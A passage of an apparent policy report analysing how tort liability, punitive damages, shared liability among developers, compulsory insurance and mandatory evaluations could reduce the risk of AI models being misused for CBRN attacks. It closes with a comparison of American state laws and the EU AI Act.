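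Weil replies that some precedents support large multiples, and that punitive damages exist partly to correct for cases in which compensation alone deters too little. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. The possible victims of an epidemic that never happened would also be outside the lawsuit. A statute could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, as Weil proposes, but it could not remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages.

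Weil answers critics who doubt that juries can estimate the risk of a catastrophe by arguing that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier, with less information. After an incident, evaluators know how the model failed and can choose better tests. They would still have to judge the risk from what the developer knew, or should have known, at release, which protects developers from being judged in hindsight but makes the jury's task harder.

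Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if catastrophes come without smaller incidents first. If a release has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing an incident that leads to damages, the award in the example would have to be $100 billion, which is most of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June 2026. Nobody can sue over near misses that hurt no one, such as the suspicious biological work for which Anthropic banned several users in 2026.

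A developer might also prevent small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The formula's last fraction is meant to discourage this. Suppose a model is likely to cause two incidents of equal size, an attack with a weapon and a poisoning caused by bad household advice. Halving the risk of attacks would halve the risk of an epidemic, while halving the risk of bad advice would reduce it by only a tenth. Under the formula, the developer would then pay $833 million for the attack and $167 million for the poisoning. Halving the risk of attacks would lower the developer's expected punitive damages from $1 billion to $500 million, while halving only the risk of bad advice would lower them to $900 million.

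The developer avoids punitive damages only by preventing every payable incident. Weil sees no strong reason to expect that developers could do this without also reducing the catastrophic risk, but he accepts that other policies would be needed if they could. This seems quite possible in biology. Amateurs may cause most small attacks, while trained scientists may be more likely to start an epidemic. A filter that stopped clumsy requests could then prevent most lawsuits without reducing the largest danger.

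Large punitive awards could also make a few plaintiffs extremely rich. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests diverting part of the money to an AI safety fund. This would not weaken the deterrent as long as victims keep enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile, because deterrence depends on how much the developer pays, not on who receives it.

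### Making developers pay for one another

Another way to deal with limited assets is to make rivals pay what the responsible developer cannot. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if an AI developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the other leading developers would pay the rest, with riskier ones paying more. The idea comes from American insurance, where state associations of insurers cover claims on a failed member.

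Suppose a disaster does $1 trillion of harm and the responsible developer can pay $200 billion. Under shared liability, its four rivals would owe the remaining $800 billion, or $200 billion each if they split it equally. A safeguard that lowered the yearly chance of such a disaster by half a percentage point would then save each rival an expected $1 billion a year. Rivals that might otherwise even gain customers from the disaster would therefore have a reason to inspect one another, share safety research and press a careless developer to improve. Friedman thinks they would do this faster than a regulator, because they understand the technology better.

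Developers may still leave the monitoring to their rivals. If effective inspections cost $2 billion a year, the four developers would gain $4 billion between them, but none would pay for the inspections alone. Friedman expects developers to negotiate joint agreements, and suggests an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

His method of measuring risk is less convincing. He expects a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and revenue to reward safer developers, but those factors mostly measure size. Two developers of the same size would pay the same share even if only one had good safeguards, so the formula itself would give neither a reason to improve its safeguards.

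Sharing the cost could create moral hazard, since a developer may take less care if others will pay for its mistakes. Friedman would mostly avoid this by making rivals pay only after the responsible developer had exhausted its own assets. That developer would have as much to lose as before, so only pressure from its rivals could improve its behaviour. He also considers rescuing a developer before it fails, for example if it were close to a major safety breakthrough, and making it repay the others over time. A developer that expected such a rescue would have less reason to be careful.

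The combined assets of a few developers would still not cover the worst disasters; Friedman cites an estimate that COVID cost the United States $16 trillion. His plan also depends on courts finding the first developer liable, so it doesn't help victims who can't prove which model the attacker used. American law could not easily make foreign developers contribute. Large companies might also have to pay for disasters caused by small open-weight developers, which would give them a reason to lobby against those developers whether or not the developers' models were dangerous.

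### Whether liability should lead or fill gaps

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, and see liability as a way to fill gaps. They argue that lawsuits come too late, that victims may never discover that AI was involved, and that victims cannot collect more than a company can pay. The developers most likely to release a dangerous model may also underestimate its risks the most, so the threat of damages would not deter them. A regulator could require every developer to take precautions, including those that underestimate the risks.

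They still want liability alongside regulation. Courts can judge each new technology as it appears, and companies may find it harder to influence judges in many states than to influence a single agency. Liability also encourages precautions beyond the legal minimum, because meeting a regulation does not normally prove that a company took reasonable care.

Weil wants liability to be the main tool for reducing AI risk. He argues that regulators know less about AI than developers do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. Regulators can require safety practices that already exist but can't easily make companies discover new ones. He agrees that courts are slow, but thinks a statute could announce the liability rules in advance and change developers' behaviour before any trial. He also supports requiring developers to carry insurance.

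Weil accepts regulation where liability fails, which narrows the disagreement. For example, a developer may be unable to protect its model weights from a foreign state, however much it would owe after a theft. An open-weight release may also help rivals catch up and make the industry less careful, but no court would hold the developer that released the model liable for an accident at another company.

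Ramakrishnan has moved further towards regulation. In a 2024 newspaper article, he suggested building on tort law because detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026, he thought highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that governments or independent experts urgently needed the power to check developers' work before anyone was harmed. A lawsuit could plausibly make the developer pay in full for an attack that kills five people, which supports Weil's argument. For an epidemic, his argument depends on smaller incidents happening first and on courts estimating very small probabilities fairly well.

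### The law in late 2026

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would reduce liability for the largest harms. It would protect developers of models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The "critical harms" it covers include 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, and the use of AI to develop CBRN weapons, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

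A developer that was careless but not reckless would therefore owe nothing after an attack the bill covered, even if it could afford to pay. If the clause on CBRN weapons has no minimum number of victims, as Tech Newsday's summary suggests, the bill would also block lawsuits over small attacks, the cases in which Weil wants courts to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe.

The bill gives developers a reason to publish information they might otherwise hide for fear of lawsuits, but publishing a report costs much less than running good safeguards. According to BillTrack50, a developer could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by signing a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. The law would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned in 2024 that conditional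 shields like the bill's weaken the incentive to do more than the conditions require.

OpenAI supports the bill. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, an advocacy group, gave it a slim chance of passing. He said that 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though the poll question, as he described it, did not mention the bill's conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Senate's committee on AI and social media on 18 February, and PPC Land reports that the committee's deadline was 24 April. A week before that deadline, experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass and set a very low bar for companies. Another Illinois bill, SB 3261, would instead make developers liable for certain harms to children.

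The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. It would settle whether AI systems are products, but victims of a CBRN attack would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused their injuries. A separate bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy covers hacking but not CBRN misuse. California already bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but that law would help little when the developer blames a human attacker.

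The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove that a developer's fault caused an injury, but withdrew it in 2025. A new product liability directive remains, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defects even if they were not careless. Courts may presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof too difficult and the claim is likely to be true. If a third party's act also contributed to the harm, that does not reduce what the manufacturer owes.

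Victims would still have to persuade a court that a model was defective because it helped an attacker, and no European court has ruled on that question. The directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December, and it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Some open-weight models may therefore be exempt, even though their developers are least able to stop misuse after release.

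## The insurance market and compulsory cover

An insurer that covers a developer's damages has its own reason to prevent an attack, but only if a court could make the developer pay. Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, disputes the idea that insurance without liability would make AI companies bear the costs they create. If the Illinois bill SB 3444 excused a careless developer from paying after an attack, the developer's insurer would owe nothing either, and neither would save money by preventing one.

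### What developers can buy

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI. A general liability policy pays for injuries and damaged property, and a technology policy pays for losses from faulty products or advice. If an AI system causes such a loss, the policy may cover it by default. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout reports that in 2025 brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as losses from AI systems inventing facts. Courts also tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour.

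Insurers have since begun to exclude AI explicitly. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state records which found that insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, across 49 states, by mid-2026. A filed exclusion doesn't necessarily appear in every customer's policy, so the count is better evidence of what insurers want to exclude than of what they now refuse to cover. Some insurers sell separate AI policies, but these have gaps too. Some exclude systems that the customer can't explain, and others cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, which is unlikely to include building a weapon.

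Weapons exclusions are much older. Trout thinks it almost certain that existing policies exclude nuclear and radiological harm and warlike acts, and he expects insurers to exclude chemical and biological harm from AI cover whenever they legally can. Experience with terrorism insurance supports his view. The US government has shared insurers' terrorism losses since 2002, yet most commercial property policies still exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks.

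Insurers also offer only small amounts of cover. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), relaying Financial Times reporting, puts OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, a disputed figure. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported cover.

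In its October 2026 share-offering document, Anthropic warns that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", as National Law Review reports. It also warns, in a passage quoted by CBS News, that even all insurers together may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Insurance industry figures support this second warning. Trout puts the surplus available to American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so an epidemic that did $1 trillion of harm would leave almost nothing for the year's storms, fires and car crashes.

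### How insurance can raise or lower care

Insurance creates moral hazard, but a policy's terms can limit it. Suppose a developer faces a 1% yearly chance of an attack that does $10 billion of harm, and has enough money to pay for all of it. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. The table shows how different kinds of cover affect the developer's decision whether to adopt the safeguard. A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays instead of the insurer.

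| Cover | Yearly saving to the developer | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| $1 billion deductible, fixed premium | $5 million | No |
| $1 billion deductible, premium that follows the risk | $50 million, of which $45 million is a lower premium | Yes |
| Full cover, sold only to developers with the safeguard | Depends on how much it needs the cover | Yes, if the law requires cover |

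The last two arrangements work only if the insurer inspects the safeguard to find out whether it is running and how well it works. An insurer can also refuse to pay a customer that broke the policy's terms. It can fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules, as American car insurers did when they paid for crash tests and campaigned for compulsory airbags.

Insurers have a mixed record of reducing the risks they cover. Trout cites a study in which American drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, though safer drivers were also more likely to agree to monitoring. Insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes led to more pollution, while insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced it. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have mostly taught them how to avoid being sued.

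Compulsory cover can give a developer that could not pay for a disaster a new reason to take care. In the worked example of the $1 trillion disaster, a start-up with $5 billion in assets spends nothing on care. If the law made it buy $20 billion of cover, and the premium followed the risk exactly, it would behave as though it had $25 billion at stake and would spend $100 million. The same rule would not change the behaviour of the firm with $50 billion.

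### Trout's two questions

Trout asks when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. He works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the answer. He notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), a shorter statement of his case, that he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it.

Trout first considers what already distorts a firm's incentives. If a firm were taking the right amount of care, insurance could only weaken its incentive to do so. Insurance can help when firms cannot pay for disasters, underinvest in shared research or ignore rare events, and he sees several such problems among AI developers.

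He then asks whether insurers would correct them. His review of other insurance markets suggests that insurers try harder under certain conditions, and CBRN misuse meets only some of these.

| Insurers do more to prevent losses when | CBRN misuse of AI |
|---|---|
| Customers are few and large | True of the leading developers, not of the many firms that adapt open-weight models |
| Each policy is worth more than about $100 million | True only if the law requires it |
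| Losses are accidental | False, since an attacker plans them |
| Technology changes slowly | False |
| Claims follow soon after the mistake | Uncertain, since an attack could come years after a model's release |
| The insurer specialises in the industry, or its customers own it | No such insurer exists yet |

Trout limits his general claim to accidents and writes that insurers "will never replace the police". An attacker can't insure against harm he intends, but a developer that carelessly helps him can insure against that harm, because for the developer the attack is an accident. Trout wants his proposed insurance mandate to include CBRN harm, though he accepts that insurers face extra obstacles when criminals cause the loss.

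One of these obstacles is that attackers can switch to another developer's model. An insurer that covers only one developer benefits when a new safeguard drives an attacker to a rival's model, even though the attacker's intended victims are no safer. If the same insurer covered every capable developer, it would benefit only when the attacker gave up or failed, so its interest would be much closer to the public's. Attackers could still turn to open-weight models from uninsured developers.

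### The mandate that Trout prefers

Trout would require insurance only from the few developers with the most advanced models, and only for named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer rated highly for financial strength, and the policy could not exclude CBRN harm. He contrasts this with a rule that makes thousands of businesses carry $100 million of cover for every kind of AI harm. Under that rule, he expects insurers would spend little effort on each customer and wait to learn the risk from claims. Insurers can't learn about catastrophes this way, because the first claim could ruin them.

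A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself, even through a captive. Many large companies own a captive, which is a subsidiary that insures only its parent. It has little independence from the parent and would do nothing to make rivals cooperate. If the law allowed captives, Google and Microsoft would probably use theirs, and smaller developers would have to find scarce and expensive cover.

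Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the policy's limit. He expects hardly any would sell more than $500 million. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. Members would pay according to their risk, share research and lend the mutual their engineers. They would also have a reason to monitor one another, as they would under the plan for shared residual liability. If developers refused to form a mutual, the government could force insurance companies to create a joint pool, which would charge more than a mutual would.

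The premium alone would be a weak incentive. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a full $2 billion payout from 1% to 0.5%. This saves the insurer an expected $10 million a year, so the premium would fall by only about that much. The start-up with $5 billion would behave as though it had $7 billion at stake and would still spend nothing. Trout thinks that beyond some level of damage, higher stakes no longer make developers take more care. If so, a modest limit on cover would weaken the incentive only slightly, but he gives no evidence of where that level lies.

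The mutual's main power would be to refuse cover. A developer that had to be insured could not operate without meeting the mutual's conditions, so the mutual would act much like a licensing body run by the companies it licensed. Insurers are exempt from much of US antitrust law, but not from its ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude a rival arbitrarily. Its members might also prefer easy conditions. Trout points out that under negligence a monopoly insurer can profit from low standards across an industry, because courts judge each company partly by what the others do. This is why he wants strict liability for these catastrophes.

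In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld describes a cost of strict liability that its supporters tend to overlook. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover for their injuries. When companies insure against the same injuries, the public pays for that cover a second time through higher prices, so strict liability could leave people worse off unless it made them much safer. This objection is strongest against a broad mandate for everyday harms, because a policy that pays only after a catastrophe would duplicate far less existing cover.

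### What nuclear power suggests

When the American government opened nuclear power to private companies, most utilities refused to build plants because they could not buy affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made cover compulsory, set a limit on liability and promised government money for damage above the insured amount. Today the nuclear industry provides that additional money.

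| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own cover | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million for each site |
| Industry pool | The owners of all large reactors, after an accident at any of them | Up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of about $25 million |
| Above the cap | Nobody automatically, although Congress has promised to consider further help | Everything beyond about $16 billion |

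The operator's insurance also covers anyone else at fault, such as the company that built the reactor. Many other countries go further and make the operator the only party victims can sue. After a serious release of radiation, the operator gives up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. These rules avoid years of argument over who should pay and let insurers concentrate their money in one policy.

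They also leave a careless operator paying little of the damages. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm outside the plant. The insurers pay the first $500 million, and the owners of about 95 reactors divide the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. The operator that had the accident owes the same $100 million per reactor as one whose reactors ran perfectly. It would still lose an expensive plant and perhaps its licence, which may worry it more than the damages. Other operators would pay most of the damages, so they have a strong reason to inspect it.

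Trout reports that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90% while each plant has produced more electricity, and he gives insurers a good part of the credit. But federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, and the industry's own institute began inspecting plants in the same period. No comparable group of American plants went without insurance, so nobody can say how much insurance contributed.

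Insurers can at least tell well-run nuclear plants from badly run ones. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who inspect reactors and add a surcharge where they find problems. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the federal regulator's findings and the industry's private safety scores. The government, by contrast, priced its share of the risk by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so running a plant well did not lower the operator's fee.

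The cap is a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers bear the harm above it. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put its value at about $600,000 a year for each reactor, which is less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. That estimate depends on the chance of a kind of accident that has never happened in the United States. If an accident would do $100 billion of harm above the cap, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 makes the subsidy worth $1 million a year per reactor, and 1 in 10,000 makes it worth $10 million. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has come to several times the American cap.

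If an AI law capped liability at $16 billion, developers would be liable for less than 2% of the harm from an epidemic that cost $1 trillion.

### The state as insurer of last resort

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the state insure against AI disasters too large for private insurers. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected harm from such disasters. Developers would pay before any disaster, so they could not escape the fee by going bankrupt afterwards or because an attacker had deleted the chats linking the disaster to their model.

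A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. The probability of each disaster would come from a yearly survey of experts, including developers' staff, who know the most but have a reason to play down the risk. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

Suppose the survey question is whether a certain kind of model has more than a 0.1% chance of causing an epidemic. Respondents predict on average that 25% will answer yes, but 40% do. A yes scores the logarithm of 40/25, or +0.47, and a no scores the logarithm of 60/75, or −0.22. People who hold a view tend to treat it as evidence that others hold it too, so they expect it to be more common than the average prediction. Each respondent therefore expects to score best by answering honestly, provided most others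 do too.

The method can reward honest estimates, but it cannot make them accurate when nobody knows the risk. For a $1 trillion disaster, the low and high estimates of outbreak risk in Parry and colleagues' survey imply total fees of $50 million and $10 billion, even though every respondent may have answered honestly.

Developers would also have reasons to lie that outweigh the reward. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, but the developer could still gain by exaggerating its competitors' risks. He relies on independent experts outnumbering developers, and on heavy fines for collusion. He also recommends basing the fee partly on computing power. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault he finds in the nuclear formula, because two developers that used the same amount would pay the same even if only one had good safeguards. To reward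 care, the survey would have to cover each developer separately.

The fees could help pay for safety research, with the state adding more to projects that several developers support. Under the formula Trout adopts, a project that gets $4 million from one developer receives no public money, but one that gets $1 million from each of four developers receives $12 million of it. This gives developers a financial reason to agree on research that all of them can use.

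### Objections from cyber insurance

Insurers began covering cyberattacks more than two decades ago, when that risk was also new. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers did little to make their customers safer, and they expect AI insurers to do no better.

Insurers lacked data on cyberattacks because most companies did not have to report them and kept quiet to protect their reputations. Past claims were also a poor guide when attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff name AI-assisted chemical and biological attacks among the risks for which insurers will probably never have many incidents to study.

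Insurers also struggled to judge how careful a customer was. They relied on long questionnaires that missed technical details, and set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. Insurers could have inspected customers more closely, but customers disliked inspections and could switch to another insurer. Insurers also did not know which security measures worked best, partly because the lawyers they hired after an attack sometimes kept the findings out of written records that victims could use in court.

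This last habit would be especially harmful in AI. An insurer pays only if a court holds the developer liable, so it can save money by making an attack less likely or by making the developer's part in it harder to prove. Paying lawyers may cost less than preventing attacks. Trout agrees that this is a serious problem and wants disclosure rules and liability without proof of fault. These measures would stop insurers from arguing that a developer had been careful enough, but victims would still have to show that its model had helped the attacker.

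Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they agree on requiring certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which protections prevent the most harm.

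Trout also cites insurers' profits. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premium income. This is good evidence that they charged enough overall, but it is little help in judging whether they charged careful customers less. Trout also concedes that insurers stayed profitable partly by excluding catastrophes.

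He argues that even a crude premium may do some good. If it rises with a developer's size and number of users, it makes rapid growth more expensive, which matters when developers are racing. For CBRN misuse, such a premium is poorly targeted, since it charges for millions of harmless users as well as the rare dangerous one. Schwarcz and Wolff would start with compulsory reporting of risks and incidents, although they admit that regulators, too, would have trouble deciding which safeguards to require.

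### Pricing an attack that has not happened

Insurers have priced at least one rare disaster fairly well with almost no claims to study. Trout cites a 1981 analysis which found that nuclear insurers were charging as though a reactor would have a serious accident once in 400 years of operation. The latest government study had put the rate at once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review found that the insurers' figure was more accurate. But premiums also include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have believed the risk was lower than their premiums implied. At one accident per 400 years of operation, 95 reactors would have one about every four years, but no American power reactor has melted down since 1979. Plants may have become safer, or the insurers may have overestimated the risk.

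Terrorism is a closer comparison than reactor accidents, because terrorists, like people who misuse AI, try to defeat safeguards. Insurers handled terrorism badly. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They then withdrew cover or raised its price so sharply that O'Hare airport in Chicago paid over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Since then, specialists have built models of terrorist attacks, and prices now vary at least by industry. Underwriters told Trout that they put little trust in the models but preferred them to nothing.

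Trout concludes that insurers handle dangers they have recognised reasonably well and those they never considered badly. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and came through COVID fairly well, while insurers that covered lost business income had not foreseen long lockdowns. CBRN misuse is now a recognised danger, but whereas life insurers had records of earlier epidemics, no record exists of how often AI makes a plot succeed that would otherwise have failed.

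An insurer can still measure some of what it needs. Trout notes that testers can attack a live model cheaply, whereas nobody could melt down a reactor as a test. If the same testers got dangerous help in 2% of attempts on developer A's model and 20% of attempts on developer B's, the insurer would know that A's safeguards were better and could offer A a discount, even if it did not know how many real attackers would try. The tests would have to change constantly, because attackers will look for whatever the testers missed, and the insurer would learn little from them about open-weight models that users later retrain.

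If $2 billion of cover cost 6% to 10% of that sum, the yearly premium would be $120 million to $200 million. A 20% discount would then save A between $24 million and $40 million, roughly what Anthropic's cheapest classifiers would have cost it in 2025. An insurer that could only rank developers might therefore persuade them to buy the cheaper safeguards, but it could not tell them whether a $1 billion programme was worth the money. For that, it would need to know the chance of an attack much more precisely than the experts do, since their estimates differ by a factor of 200.

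## Mandatory evaluation and other direct regulation

A government can require a developer to test a model or add safeguards before releasing it, whether or not a victim could later win a lawsuit. Insurers can influence a developer only through the price and terms of a policy, and only if a court could make the developer pay damages.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether they could escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

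Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it works best when the firm understands the risk better than officials do. Developers know more about their models and what each safeguard costs, but governments know more about weapons and the people who try to build them, and they keep much of that knowledge secret. Anthropic built its classifier for nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons. In biology and chemistry, more of the science is public, so officials have less of an advantage.

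Developers' limited ability to pay damages is a reason to prefer regulation over liability only for the largest attacks, which would cause more damage than any developer could cover. A rule that requires precautions beforehand still works in those cases because it doesn't depend on the developer being able to pay afterwards.

Developers' ability to escape lawsuits is a serious problem for harms of any size, because victims may be unable to prove that an attacker used a particular model. But an inspector can check whether a safeguard works without knowing who will attack or when.

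Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator must examine harmless products too. AI is a partial exception because few companies train the most capable models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold in American state laws, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If each evaluation cost $10 million, testing 30 models would cost $300 million and testing 200 would cost $2 billion. In the expert forecasts discussed earlier, a whole package of safeguards was worth roughly $8.5 billion a year, though testing would provide only part of that value.

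The case for regulation is therefore strongest for epidemics. A lawsuit may be enough for a small attack that used a hosted model whose chat records survive.

A regulator can also make expensive mistakes. In the worked example of the $1 trillion disaster, a firm that has $50 billion and is certain to be held liable spends $100 million on care, and the total cost to society is $5.1 billion a year. A rule requiring the best level of care, $1 billion, would cut that to $3 billion. If officials overestimated what extra safeguards achieve and required $5 billion, the total would be $6 billion, more than with no rule.

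Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack information and firms can escape paying for harm. Suppose cautious officials require only $100 million of care. A $50 billion firm that courts would hold liable one time in five then spends $100 million instead of nothing, which saves society $4.9 billion a year. A trillion-dollar firm that is certain to be held liable still chooses to spend $1 billion.

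### What a mandatory evaluation does

If the law requires a developer to test a trained model for CBRN misuse, the developer's staff, outside testers or government testers could do the work. The staff know the model best, but they work for a company that wants to sell it. Outside testers are more independent, but they need the developer to give them time and a version of the model without its safeguards. Government testers can also use classified information about weapons.

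The testers then measure what the model can do without safeguards, and how often they can get dangerous help despite them. The first measurement matters most for an open-weight model, because users can remove most safeguards. Testers also need a baseline. Under California's SB 53, a risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than this general kind of AI model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer can therefore use textbooks and websites as a baseline, but not a rival's model. Otherwise, each release could seem harmless because the last one was nearly as dangerous, which is the problem with Reflection's comparison of its Beam model with Kimi K3.

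Someone also has to decide, preferably before the test, which results count as dangerous. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon is one of the listed causes. But the developer chooses which test scores would indicate such a risk.

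Who sees evaluation results matters because publishing them in full could show attackers where a model is useful or poorly guarded. In California, large developers publish summaries, in which they may black out sensitive passages, but they must keep the full text for five years. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

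Finally, the law has to specify what happens if a model fails. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and each dangerous one would add $1 billion of expected harm. A test catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags nine of the 90 safe ones. If the law requires a $200 million safeguard for each flagged model, and the safeguard removes the danger, developers spend $3.4 billion and prevent $8 billion of harm. Requiring the safeguard for all 100 models would cost $20 billion and prevent $10 billion of harm. The test is valuable because it directs spending toward the models that need it. If developers only have to publish the results, the test prevents harm only when embarrassment, customers or the fear of lawsuits makes them act.

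### Duties to publish, test, undergo audits and withhold

Most American rules so far require developers to publish information. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. It may publish the report on the day it releases the model, so officials have no guaranteed time to object before release. Objecting afterward is too late for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

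The American state laws require testing only indirectly. A developer must describe its approach to testing in a framework and then follow it, so a developer that promises few tests is required to run only those few. Because the state can fine a developer for breaking its framework, an ambitious promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. The developer may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

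Illinois will require annual audits of whether developers did what they promised. Such an audit might well have revealed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers for contractors' chats. But an auditor who checks compliance with a weak framework can approve a dangerous model.

None of the state laws requires a developer to withhold a model that fails a test. New York's legislature passed a version of its RAISE Act in 2025 that would have banned releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text has no such ban. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the EU AI Act, promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

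The state laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents, but CBRN misuse counts only if it has already caused harm. Anthropic banned several users in 2026 for suspicious biological work, which would not qualify because it caused no known harm. Regulators will therefore hear little about the near misses that could help them judge the risk.

### The laws compared

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York and Illinois then copied much of SB 53's wording. In the table, a large developer is one that has yearly revenue above $500 million and has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model.

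| Law | Scope | CBRN duty | Outside check | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Evaluate and reduce serious risks; the code names CBRN | Code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions; Commission can test | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
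| California SB 53 | Mainly large developers | Publish and follow a framework | Developer describes its use of outsiders | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large developers | Same, described "in detail" | As in California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly large developers | Publish and follow a framework | Yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
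| California SB 813 | Auditors seeking state approval | None | Voluntary audits by approved organisations | Criteria due May 2027 | None for developers |
| California AB 1405 | Firms that audit compliance with state AI law | None | Auditors must register and be independent | Registration compulsory from January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |

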